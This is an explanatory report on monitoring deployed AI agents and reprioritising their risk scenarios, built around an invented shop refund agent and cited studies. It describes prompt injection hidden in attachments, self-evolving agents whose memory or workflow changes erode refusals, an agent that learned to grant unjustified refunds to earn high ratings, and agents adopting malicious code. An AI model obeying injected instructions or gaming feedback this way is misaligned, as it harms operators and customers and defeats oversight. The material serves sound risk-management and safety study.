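# Runtime monitoring and reprioritisation of risk scenarios for deployed AI agents

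## Risk scenarios and the cycle of monitoring and re-evaluation

An AI agent is a system, built on a large model, that plans and acts through tools to reach a goal. For example, a shop's agent can read a customer's complaint, look up the order and issue a refund without an employee's involvement. Before release, a careful organisation writes a scenario list, which ranks the ways the agent could cause harm so that the worst get attention first. Each entry is a risk scenario, which describes a course of events that leads to harm and gives its likelihood and consequence.

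The list of risk scenarios describes the agent on the day it was assessed. Afterwards, its model, memory, tools and uses all change. A scenario from the bottom of the list may become the most serious, and harms that nobody wrote down may appear. An organisation can detect these changes through runtime monitoring, which means repeatedly measuring the agent while it is in real use. It can then reprioritise the scenarios, reordering the list in light of the new evidence, and the new order sometimes gives it reason to reconsider how it built the agent. Software engineers have judged designs against ranked scenarios since the 1990s. Methods for keeping the ranking current while an agent runs are much newer, and there is little evidence for them.

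### Agents and their architecture

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses a standard definition in which an agent has four parts: a language model that reasons and plans, modules that take in text, images and the output of tools, modules that act on other programs or devices, and a memory that keeps information between interactions. *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separates short-term memory, which is limited to what the model can take in at once, from long-term memory of past events and experience. It also adds guardrails, which are components that check, limit or block what the agent takes in or does. An agent's architecture is its components (model, memory, tools, guardrails, logging) and the connections between them.

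The running example is an invented shop whose refund agent handles 1,000 episodes a day. An episode is one recorded run of the agent on one task, here one customer's claim. The agent has a language model, a memory of earlier dealings with each customer, and tools that read attachments, edit the order database and send payments. A guardrail blocks any refund larger than the price paid, and a log records every step. If the model alone, in a chat window, wrote that it was sending $1,500 to a stranger, a filter could remove the sentence, but a filter could not undo a payment the agent had sent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* puts this irreversibility first among the differences between language model safety and agent safety.

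Changing the components around a model can change how often it behaves unsafely. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke et al., 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software layer outside the model that holds its standing instructions, session state, tool connections and permissions. The researchers planted an attack in each of 328 office tasks, for example inside an uploaded file or a web page, and ran every combination of model and harness once on every task. They defined unsafe behaviour in advance, counting forbidden attempts as well as completed harm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro behaved unsafely in 76.5% of runs in one harness and 89.9% in another, a difference of 44 tasks. GPT-5.5 ranged from 64.6% to 66.5%, a difference of six tasks that chance could easily produce. No harness was the safest for all five models. In 97% of the unsafe runs, the agent still delivered what the user had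 asked for, so checking only the finished work would have revealed little.

On average, however, the software around the model may matter less than these figures suggest. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored about 60,000 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds (roughly, harnesses). Two of the scaffolds shifted the pooled safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question into pieces for separate model calls and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options. This scaffold also affected individual models in opposite directions, lowering Claude Opus 4.6's score on the flattery questions by 16.8 points and raising Llama 4's on the same questions by 18.8. Gringras tested answers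 to questions rather than payments or deletions, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a refund agent. The advice to test the exact configuration that will go into use still applies, and Zhou and colleagues recommend the same.

Giving a model tools can change its behaviour even when nothing else changes. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models with and without tools under the same prompts, policies and settings. Some models that complied fully in text behaved in high-risk ways once they had working tools. The experiment covered one domain in a simulated setting. It also counted attempted violations separately from those that took effect, and found that an outside guardrail can hide persistent attempts by blocking them all. The shop could therefore see no bad refunds in a month when the guardrail blocked a hundred attempts.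 *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a set of multi-turn tests of agents, treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. A scenario list has to fit that whole combination, so the shop cannot adopt one from the model's supplier.

### What a risk scenario contains

The form of the list goes back to nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes the scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the complete set:

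R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the refund agent N is 3. All the figures in this starting list are invented.

| Priority | Scenario | Events per 10,000 episodes | Loss per event | Expected loss per 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C: the agent deletes order records | 0.1 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 | A: the agent sends a refund to the wrong account | 2 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 3 | B: the agent obeys an instruction hidden in an attachment | 0.5 | $1,500 | $750 |

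The agent handles 10,000 episodes in ten days. On these figures, the shop can expect a misdirected refund every five days, a successful hidden instruction every 20 days and a deletion every 100 days.

The last column multiplies likelihood by loss. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk this way because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. Scenario C will cost the shop nothing in about nine ten-day periods out of ten and $20,000 in the tenth, so the $2,000 in the table is an average that no single period will match. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep a whole curve, which gives, for every level of damage, how often something at least that bad happens. The shop's curve has three steps: 2.6 events per 10,000 episodes cost $500 or more, 0.6 cost $1,500 or more, and 0.1 cost $20,000 or more. Expected loss is still convenient for ranking scenarios, and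 it gives the order C, A, B. But a shop that a single $20,000 loss would bankrupt has more reason to worry about C than the expected loss indicates.

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish frequency from probability, which matters when the numbers come from a short history. A frequency is what one would count over a very long run of the same activity, and a probability is a degree of belief about something not yet known. The 0.1 in the table is a frequency, but the shop is very unlikely to have counted it. If the figure is right, the chance of seeing no deletion in the first 90 days is about 41%, so a shop that has seen none cannot tell whether the true figure is 0.1 or 0.01. Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition therefore replaces the single pᵢ with a probability curve over the possible frequencies, which evidence from operation later narrows.

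Kaplan and Garrick's scheme also covers harms missing from the list. They argued that risk is relative to the observer. Their example was a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was safe to reach into his mailbox because he didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Critics had similarly objected that a large study of reactor accidents listed a finite number of scenarios out of infinitely many, and that the ones to fear were those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added an entry N + 1, called "other", for everything the list leaves out. In their view, this replaces an unanswerable worry with a question about how often "other" scenarios occur, on which there is always some evidence. None has happened so far, because any that had would already be listed separately. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can turn that record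 into an estimate of frequency.

The argument is weaker for an agent than for a reactor. It assumes that somebody would have noticed the event, but a refund agent can satisfy the customer while leaking data. It also assumes that past operation was with the same kind of machine, but a clean record under last year's model is weaker evidence about this year's. Finally, Kaplan and Garrick showed how to estimate the frequency of "other" but not how to quantify its damage. The entry is still worth keeping, if only because it shows that the list is incomplete.

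### Writing a scenario that an engineer can test

"The agent obeys an instruction hidden in an attachment" is enough for a list but too vague for an engineer who has to decide whether the design can handle it. Software architects use a six-part template, which Len Bass, Paul Clements and Rick Kazman set out in *System Quality Attributes*, a section of their textbook *Software Architecture in Practice*. They argue that words such as "modifiable" mean nothing by themselves, because every system is modifiable in some respects and rigid in others. A scenario therefore names the circumstances and a measurable result. They distinguish general scenarios, which could apply to any system, from concrete ones written for a particular system. Here is scenario B in concrete form, again with invented details.

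| Part | Meaning | Scenario B for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what causes the event | A fraudster posing as a customer |
| Stimulus | The event that reaches the system | A receipt whose invisible text tells the agent to pay a different account |
| Environment | The conditions at the time | Normal operation at night, with no staff on duty |
| Artefact | The parts affected | The attachment reader, the planning component and the payment tool |
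| Response | What the system should do | Treat the text as part of the receipt, judge the claim by the usual rules and flag the case |
| Response measure | How to tell whether it did | No money goes to an account other than the one that paid, and staff see the flag by 9 a.m. |

An organisation that wants to test its agent and rank its risks has to fill in both the template and the triplet, because only the template records what the system should do and only the triplet includes a likelihood.

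Filling in the source and the stimulus also shows which factors determine the likelihood. Scenario B happens when a malicious attachment arrives and the attack on the agent succeeds. Tests before release provide evidence only about the second factor. In the *AgentS4D* experiment, attacks planted in uploaded files led to unsafe behaviour in 64.5% of runs, excluding inconclusive runs and safe runs with no evidence that the agent had encountered or guarded against the attack. If the refund agent were equally vulnerable, the 0.5 events per 10,000 episodes in the table would correspond to fewer than one malicious attachment per 10,000 claims. If fraudsters sent ten per 10,000 claims instead, the figure would rise to about six, even though the agent had not changed. Only observing the agent in use can show how many attacks arrive.

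### Scenarios as a test of the architecture

The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, uses such scenarios in a step-by-step procedure. *ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000) describes nine steps. Stakeholders, from managers to testers, first hear about the method, the business goals and the proposed design. The architect names the main design approaches. A small group then breaks the general aim of a good system down into qualities such as security and speed, and these into concrete scenarios. The evaluators analyse the design against the most important scenarios. The whole group then proposes further scenarios and votes on them, the evaluators repeat the analysis with the scenarios that get the most votes, and everyone hears the results.

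Some scenarios describe ordinary use. Growth scenarios describe expected changes, such as a new message type or twice the traffic, and exploratory scenarios push the system to extremes to expose hidden assumptions. The small group gives each of its scenarios one grade for its importance to the system's success and another for how hard the architects think it will be to achieve. The grades are High, Medium and Low because Kazman and colleagues found that people could not reliably make finer distinctions. Neither grade measures the likelihood of harm, so an ATAM ranking and the refund agent's expected-loss ranking can order the same scenarios differently and both be correct.

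The analysis looks for decisions that might cause trouble. A sensitivity point is a part of the design on which some measurable quality strongly depends. Suppose the shop required an employee to approve every refund above a certain amount. The lower the limit, the less money the agent could wrongly refund, so the limit would be a sensitivity point for security. A lower limit would also make customers wait longer, and because it would improve one quality while worsening another, ATAM would call it a tradeoff point. Kazman and colleagues wanted an inexpensive way to find the risky decisions early, before anyone had spent much on building the system, rather than an exact prediction of performance. They had also applied the method to older systems, usually when a major modification was due.

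### AgentArcEval and its runtime steps

ATAM assumes that the important design decisions have already been made when the evaluators meet. Lu and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research organisation CSIRO, argue that this no longer holds for agents. A user gives an agent only a broad goal, and the agent breaks it into tasks, picks its tools and in effect assembles part of the system while running. Within limits set by guardrails, it also makes choices that people used to make, such as between cost and convenience. Because the agent keeps changing, an earlier risk assessment can become outdated. Lu and colleagues reviewed 119 studies on architecture evaluation and judged that none of the existing methods suited agents without adaptation. Their own method, AgentArcEval, explicitly extends ATAM, and Kazman is one of the co-authors.

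The method starts with four preparatory steps. The evaluators establish the agent's purpose, go through the laws, standards and policies that apply to it, use these to determine the qualities and guardrails it must have, and review its architecture with the project team. The work then divides, and on the design side the evaluators define scenarios and rank them by importance, potential impact and risk, and relevance to the agent's goals. They analyse the architecture against the ranked scenarios and recommend improvements.

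The two steps that ATAM lacks take place at runtime. The first is to monitor and assess risks continuously, to detect those that emerge or change while the agent runs. The second is to revisit the scenarios and their priorities periodically as the agent evolves. When evaluators update the scenarios, they return to analysing and improving the architecture, which makes the procedure a cycle. They then use data from the running system as well as the design documents.

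To help teams write scenarios, Lu and colleagues supply a catalogue of eleven general scenarios, one for each of accuracy, adaptability, efficiency, privacy, security, fairness, availability, observability, transparency, safety and contestability (the ability of users to challenge a result). They included a scenario only if the situation had occurred in a real deployment of an agent and the scenario fitted the six-part template. The first condition keeps the catalogue realistic, but it also excludes any kind of harm that no deployed agent has yet produced. Lu and colleagues call the eleven scenarios a baseline for teams to extend.

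### The Luna case

They tried the method on Luna, an assistant that gives Australian tax professionals recommendations with references to official rulings and legislation. Two of the co-authors work at Empathetic AI, the company behind Luna. The evaluators worked with the project's architects, developers and product managers to choose seven of the eleven qualities, write a concrete scenario for each, and give each scenario a priority and a threshold.

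| Quality | Priority | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High | 95% accuracy in giving relevant responses, and 95% correct references |
| Transparency | High | 95% of users understand the explanation, and 95% of references are correct |
| Contestability | High | Experts review and resolve every contested case within 48 hours |
| Privacy | High | The system filters out 99% of sensitive data |
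| Adaptability | Medium | 99% of valid feedback leads to a correct update |
| Efficiency | Medium | A repeated question gets its answer in under one second |
| Observability | Medium | The system logs every query, response and item of feedback |

The team dropped security, fairness, availability and safety because it considered only the other seven directly relevant to Luna's risks and design priorities. That may have been sensible for a tool that advises experts and moves no money, but the decision would need revisiting if the tool changed. If Luna began to file tax returns, for example, its list would lack the most important scenarios.

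The review led to changes in the design. Luna had no support for observability, so the team added a logging layer across all components that records queries, responses, user feedback, and each component's inputs and outputs. The team also extended the guardrails, which had covered only the user's prompt, to every component. Finally, it gave Luna a memory so that Luna could learn from corrections and reuse earlier answers, with a check that the law had not changed since. The memory met the adaptability scenario, but it also created a new way for Luna's behaviour to drift from what the team had just assessed.

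The case is reasonable evidence for the design-time half of the method, because a structured walkthrough found gaps and the team closed them. There is much less evidence for the runtime half. Lu and colleagues give no interval for updating the scenarios and no threshold for an alarm, and they report no reprioritisation in operation. The observability scenario comes closest to addressing these points. It begins with an alert about a growing number of low user scores, but does not specify how many low scores, or over what period. Its threshold concerns only the completeness of the log, so Luna would still pass if it recorded everything but raised the alert six months late. The method also does not specify how much evidence should raise a priority from Medium to High.

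Cost may be one reason for leaving the schedule open, as Lu and colleagues concede that evaluating and adapting an architecture after deployment is expensive. *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (2026) describes automating the work with a fixed script that directs four specialised AI agents through ATAM or its predecessor, the Software Architecture Analysis Method. The agents communicate only through a shared document, and the script prevents endless loops of conversation. Cheaper evaluations would allow more frequent ones, though somebody would still have to decide when each is due.

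### Running the cycle on the refund agent

The shop would have to fill these gaps itself. For scenario A it needs an indicator, a measured quantity taken as a sign that a scenario is becoming more or less likely, such as the share of refunds that go to an account other than the one that paid. To interpret the indicator, the shop also needs a baseline, the past behaviour it compares new values against, perhaps from the previous four weeks. An alarm goes off when the indicator departs far enough from the baseline, which may be days or weeks after the change began. This delay is the detection latency, measured in time or in number of episodes. At 1,000 episodes a day, a latency of 5,000 episodes is five days of undetected harm.

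An alarm may point to an emerging risk, one that is new or has grown since the last assessment, whether or not it was on the list. A run of misdirected refunds is easy to classify because scenario A already covers it. Other changes match no scenario on the list and may set off no alarm at all, because the shop chose its indicators based on that list. Scenario drift, the growing mismatch between the scenario list and the agent's real behaviour and use, can occur even when the indicators for A, B and C are accurate.

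The shop can set a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that starts a re-evaluation of the architecture. If the re-evaluation suggests a change, such as a stricter guardrail on payments, engineers can test it by replay, which means applying the changed rule or component to logged episodes and checking where it would have acted differently. Replay works only if the log contains every input the guardrail would have needed, such as the text of the attachment and the account number in the payment order, so the shop has to decide what to log before the first episode runs.

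## How agents change after deployment

Four kinds of change can affect the refund agent after the shop has assessed it. The shop may alter the agent, the supplier may alter the model inside it, the agent may alter its own memory or tools, or the customers and the business around it may change while the agent stays the same. In practice, these cases differ in who could know about the change and how early.

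| Change | Example at the shop | Who could know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator changes the model, prompt or tools | The shop lets the agent issue store credit | The shop | Before the change |
| The supplier changes the model behind a fixed name | The shop's requests start going to a retrained model | The supplier, and the shop if the supplier announces it | The supplier beforehand, the shop often afterwards or never |
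| The agent changes its own memory, tools or workflow | The agent stores the lesson that refunds earn high ratings | The shop, if it logs what the agent stores | From the episode in which it happens |
| Users, tasks or surroundings change | The shop starts selling laptops, or fraudsters discover the agent | Sometimes staff in another department, sometimes only the fraudsters | Anywhere from months ahead to after the first loss |

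### Changes the operator makes

The shop knows when and how it changes the agent, so it can test a new version before customers use it, but it does not know the effect in advance. Suppose customers complain about delays, and a manager adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to settle each claim in a single message. The agent then stops asking customers to confirm which account they paid from, an effect nobody considered when approving the line. This makes scenario A, the misdirected refund, more likely.

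Another company's experience with the same change is a poor guide, since in Gringras's tests the same scaffold raised one model's score and lowered another's. Within a company, the employee who edits the prompt may never have seen the scenario list, and whoever keeps the list may not hear about the edit, even if it is widely known there.

### Changes behind a fixed model name

Most operators call their model by name through an API, and the supplier can replace the model without changing the name.

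*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in its March 2023 version to 51% in its June version, while the older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. GPT-4 got worse partly because it had become less responsive to prompts asking it to reason step by step. An operator who had tuned such a prompt in March would have lost some of its benefit by June without changing anything.

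*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, provides a sharper example. In the audit, another model played a trusting user for 20 turns. GPT-5 then graded each reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion. The researchers ran 14 opening prompts through the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" in early October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August run of the same prompts from SpiralBench, the benchmark they had built on. Bad behaviour outweighed good by roughly ten to one in August, but by October good behaviour outweighed bad by a ratio of a similar order.

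The results for the older ChatGPT-4o barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in procedure is less likely to have caused the reversal. The direction of the reversal is more certain than its size. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, gave good behaviour an average intensity of 5.05 per turn and bad behaviour 1.95, a ratio of about 2.6.

Kirgis and colleagues do not identify a cause, but an update to ChatGPT is a plausible one. In an addendum to its safety documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI reports that it updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, and that the update cut undesirable responses by 65–80%. According to OpenAI's API documentation, the "latest" name points to whatever version ChatGPT currently uses. The audit's tests are dated only to "early October", so the update probably explains the change, but this is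 not certain. If it does, the change was a deliberate improvement, made under a name that was openly documented as pointing to changing versions. OpenAI described the update publicly only after releasing it, so a customer relying on the August behaviour would still have had no warning on the day.

Suppliers do announce some updates of this kind. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 28 May 2026 the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API, under the same name, to make its answers easier to read and less likely to be too long. A shorter reply from the refund agent could leave out the sentence that tells the customer which account will receive the money. The shop would have to read the notes and recognise that a change of style is relevant to scenario A.

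If the supplier offers it, the shop can ask for a dated version of the model instead of the latest one. Kirgis and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-5 as their grader, and they point out that most business customers use API names other than the chat ones they tested. A dated version should protect the shop from unannounced replacement until the supplier retires it. The shop then has to choose a new model on the supplier's schedule.

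### Changes the agent makes to itself

Some agents are built to improve with use. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe such an agent by four components, θ = (M, mem, T, W), which stand for its model, memory, tools and workflow. After task i, an update function f combines the current components with the record of the task, τᵢ, and the feedback on it, rᵢ:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

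An agent that stores something after every claim becomes a new version each time, but nobody releases that version or writes notes about it. At 1,000 episodes a day, the agent goes through 1,000 versions a day. Shao and colleagues call this process misevolution when it leads to harm, and they tested for it by measuring agents before and after they had "evolved" on ordinary work. They took the harmful requests for the test from RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 instructions to write malicious code.

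| What evolved | Model | Refusals | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Memory (AgentNet) | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3% → 11.9% | 53.1% → 75.0% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

In the SE-Agent experiment, the agent worked through 50 real software problems in three rounds and drew strategies from them. The researchers then gave it the malicious requests along with those strategies. AgentNet's memory stores past successes and failures and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. AFlow searches for a better sequence of steps without changing the agent's memory. Here it ran for 20 iterations on short programming exercises. The winning workflow, which generated three answers and picked one, looked innocuous, but the picking step favoured detailed answers. In one case it rejected a harmless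 simulation and chose code that contacted an attacker's server.

Shao and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-72B was more susceptible to the change in workflow than to the change in memory. The results for successful attacks and the proportional fall in refusals support this, but refusals fell by more percentage points with the change in memory (34.4) than with the change in workflow (30.7). The comparison is rough because the same model started from different refusal rates in the two experiments.

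The fall in SE-Agent's refusals reflects more than the strategies stored in memory, because the prompt after evolution also included an invitation to use them. When the researchers told the model to treat the memories as references and decide for itself, refusals recovered to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%, while performance did not drop on a sample of ordinary software problems. Some of the damage therefore came from how the operator presented the memory to the model, but most of it remained after the instruction changed.

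One of their simulations closely resembles the shop's business. A customer service agent dealt with a simulated customer for 100 rounds, remembering the ratings it received, and the researchers checked it on ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the cause was an unreasonable claim that the agent had refunded between rounds 50 and 60. It received a high rating for this and from then on treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. A review after round 50 would have found nothing wrong. By contrast, when models retrained themselves on coding problems they had set, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. The refund simulation used one model for both customer and agent and only ten test requests per check, so it is evidence that an abrupt change can happen, but not a good guide to how often.

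The refund agent has a separate memory for each customer, so a bad lesson from one claim would affect only that customer's later claims. This limits the harm but makes it hard to see in daily totals. If the shop pooled the memories so that the agent could learn from every claim, one generous refund could influence all 1,000 episodes the next day.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory test on 11 newer models. It used 40 prepared cases, ten each from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and each case combined a set of past experiences with a new request. In the customer service cases, where a typical failure is giving an unjustified refund, ten models gave no unsafe answers without these memories and the other gave one. With the memories, eight models answered unsafely every time and two did so nine times out of ten.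 Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any domain, with or without the memories. A warning in the prompt helped unevenly. It cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales from ten to none, but all ten of its customer service answers remained unsafe.

These effects are large and directly relevant to an agent that gives refunds. But both groups are largely from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and share several members, so the second study is not an independent replication. More importantly, the researchers designed the cases, including the past experiences, so the results show what agents do once they have misleading memories, not how often ordinary work produces them. The shop could find that out only by reading what its own agent stores.

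Results for tools differed from those for memory. Liu and colleagues had agents write a tool for one task, then gave them a similar but sensitive task in which reusing the tool could do harm. Between 24% and 56% of the 25 trials ended unsafely, depending on the model. When the agents looked for outside software and found projects containing hidden malicious code, they adopted those projects in 82% to 95% of 371 trials. A reminder about security cut that figure from 95% to under 3% for Gemini-3-Pro, but only from 88% to 83% for ByteDance's Doubao. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been faultless in the memory test, reused its tools unsafely in 40% of trials, and the reminder made no difference. An operator can therefore infer little about one kind of change from a good result on another. The refund agent cannot install or write tools, so the shop would face this risk only if it allowed the agent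 to do so.

Self-modification can also make an agent safer. In the same report, agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, spent two days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers gave one of the rewritten files to four models and exposed them to 30 web pages with hidden instructions. Attacks succeeded less often on all four models, dropping from 16 to 10 on the weakest and from one to none on the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the forum's content, since 34 of its 100 most popular posts discussed safety. Different content might have made the agents less safe.

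The experiment also shows why such changes are hard to log. OpenClaw saved what it had picked up in six forms, including notes, log files and program code. An operator who inspected only the memory database would have missed most of them.

### How soon change begins

To schedule checks, operators would like to know how soon an agent's behaviour changes. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions across 847 simulated workflows, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. Rath modelled the behaviour of several language models working together and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters, so the figure reflects its assumptions, not measurements of agents in use.

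The measurement method may also have affected the number. Rath's index scores twelve behavioural features, such as choice of tools and length of output, over rolling windows of 50 interactions, with the first 20 as the baseline. A quarter of the onsets came by interaction 52, almost as soon as the first window was full. An interaction is also a smaller unit than an episode, because a single workflow could contain hundreds of interactions, so it would be a mistake to read the figure as 73 claims, which the shop processes in under two hours.

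Even a sound estimate of this kind would measure stability, not safety. An agent that had learned to refund every claim would score very well for consistency, because it would choose the same tool and write much the same message each time. The index is useful as a list of things an operator might record, but operators should not base a schedule on the figure of 73.

### New uses for an unchanged agent

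Suppose the shop starts selling laptops. The refund agent works as before and still sends two refunds per 10,000 episodes to the wrong account, but the average loss per misdirected refund rises from $500 to $1,500. The expected loss from scenario A rises from $1,000 to $3,000 per 10,000 episodes, which is more than the $2,000 for deleted order records. The shop's indicator for A, the share of refunds going to an unfamiliar account, does not change. The purchasing department had known about the laptops for months but had no reason to tell whoever keeps the scenario list.

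Field data on how people's use of agents changes come mostly from suppliers and mostly concern programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, its own programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed near 45 seconds, so an organisation that monitored only typical stretches would have missed the change. Because the growth was smooth across releases of new models, Anthropic doubts that greater capability alone explains it and suggests that users also came to trust the agent with more ambitious work. The longest stretches shortened somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

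The tasks changed too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21% and the share spent on writing and data analysis combined rose from about 10% to 20%. Operating software includes deploying it, so mistakes can affect live systems. An October risk assessment focused on faulty bug fixes would have covered about a third of sessions then and about a fifth by April.

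*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) also found a shift in requests to Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat, from looking things up towards refining documents, within 114 days in mid-2025. New users can change the mix too, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that weekly use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, rose sharply in the first half of 2026. The suppliers were updating their products throughout, so these data do not show how use of an unchanged agent would shift. They do show that the balance of uses can change substantially within a few months, so a list of risk scenarios can become outdated just as quickly if nobody revises it.

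Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring rather than neglect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) provides some evidence against this interpretation. In its survey, 25.2% of software practitioners reported that their attention to the agent was limited or had declined, and several interviewees admitted to skipping the reasoning it displayed. Both findings could hold for different users. In either case, interrupting the agent only helps if the user notices the problem in time, and an agent can send a payment before anyone notices.

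The shop should expect something similar from the employees who review the cases its agent flags. After six months of mostly sound flags, a reviewer may take five seconds to approve a case that once took two minutes. The architecture diagram would still include the same safeguard, so the shop could see the change only in the logged review times.

The supplier cannot notice these things for the shop. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session of an agent's work, and it cannot see what checks a customer applies afterwards. The operator has the best view of changes in use, but even it cannot see fraudsters' plans.

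### Whether improvement counts as risk

One could reasonably object that most changes are improvements. Suppliers retrain models to make them better, operators edit prompts to fix problems, and people give an agent more freedom because it has performed well. The evidence above partly supports this. ChatGPT's behaviour towards vulnerable users reversed for the better, and the agents on Moltbook became harder to trick. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A shop that treated every change as a danger would waste a lot of money and might refuse updates that protect it.

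Change alone is not harm, but an agent that improves on the measure people watch can get worse on others. As the SE-Agent came to refuse fewer malicious requests, the share of software problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%. AFlow's new workflow also refused fewer malicious requests, while raising accuracy on programming exercises from 81.6% to 93.3%. Shao and colleagues also found nothing harmful in the coding problems that self-training models had set themselves, yet the models became less safe. An operator judging by the quality of finished work would have welcomed all of these changes.

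An improvement can also raise the total risk if it leads people to trust the agent with more. Suppose a new model halves the rate of misdirected refunds, from two to one per 10,000 episodes. The shop then lets the agent handle higher-value orders, which raises the average loss per mistake from $500 to $1,200. The expected loss rises from $1,000 to $1,200 per 10,000 episodes, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes.

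Even if the change improves the agent in every respect, the old list of risk scenarios is still wrong. The shop keeps paying an employee to look for a failure that has become rare, which takes time away from checking for other failures.

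## What monitoring can show about listed and unlisted risks

To find out whether scenario A, B or C has become more likely, the shop has to decide what to record and count. This is manageable for harms it has already described, but a harm that nobody has described has no indicator. The shop can find such a harm only by searching its records without knowing exactly what to look for.

### What a running agent leaves behind

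The harness can log every tool call, including details such as the order number and receiving account in a payment command, and every request it denied for lack of permission. It can also keep the customer's messages and attachments, the agent's replies, and the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Evidence from outside the agent includes complaints to the support desk, the bank statement and the nightly backup of the order database.

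Some of these records are more trustworthy than others. The bank statement doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about the payment. A logged tool call is nearly as trustworthy, because the harness writes it. The model's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, but it may leave out the part that mattered.

The shop also has to choose between checking single steps and checking whole episodes. A guardrail that compares each refund with the price paid correctly allows a $60 refund on a $60 order, but it also allows five such refunds on the same order. OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after a series of incidents and then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, because a sequence can lead to a bad outcome even if each action in it is allowed.

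Monitoring covers whatever customers send, often with no known right answer, whereas testers in an evaluation before release choose the inputs and usually know the answers. A guardrail also works on live episodes, but it must allow or block an action immediately, and each false alarm holds up a customer. Monitoring stops nothing by itself, but it can combine weak evidence from thousands of episodes. The guardrail's refusals are worth counting too.

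### From a scenario to an indicator

The six-part scenario template helps the shop find things to count. In scenario B, the shop can count stimuli, because software can detect text in an attachment that a person would not see. It can also count bad responses, which would be payment orders containing an account number that appears only in the attachment. The harm shows up later, when the bank confirms a fraud. The fraudster's identity leaves no reliable trace. Going through the template in the same way gives indicators for all three scenarios.

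| Scenario | Leading indicators | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| A: refund to the wrong account | Refunds to an account that neither paid for the order nor appears in the customer's messages | Missing refunds that staff confirm after a complaint |
| B: hidden instruction in an attachment | Attachments with invisible text; payment orders with an account number found only in an attachment | Refunds that the bank confirms as fraud |
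| C: deleted order records | Attempts to delete a record, including refused ones | Records that are in the backup but missing from the database |

A lagging indicator counts past harm, while a leading indicator counts conditions or attempts that tend to come before harm. Lagging indicators are more definite, but they provide little information about rare events. The shop expects one deletion every 100 days. If that frequency doubled, the most likely number of deletions in the next month would still be zero. Attempts should be more common, so the shop could detect a change in their number sooner. But it would have to assume that more attempts mean more danger, when the agent might only be trying to remove duplicates.

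A leading indicator also has to be specific. Suppose that in every 10,000 episodes the agent sends 120 refunds to an account other than the one that paid. Two are mistakes, and the rest are legitimate because customers change banks and lose cards. If the mistakes tripled, the count would rise from 120 to 124. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 11 in either direction (the square root of 120), so nobody would notice the increase.

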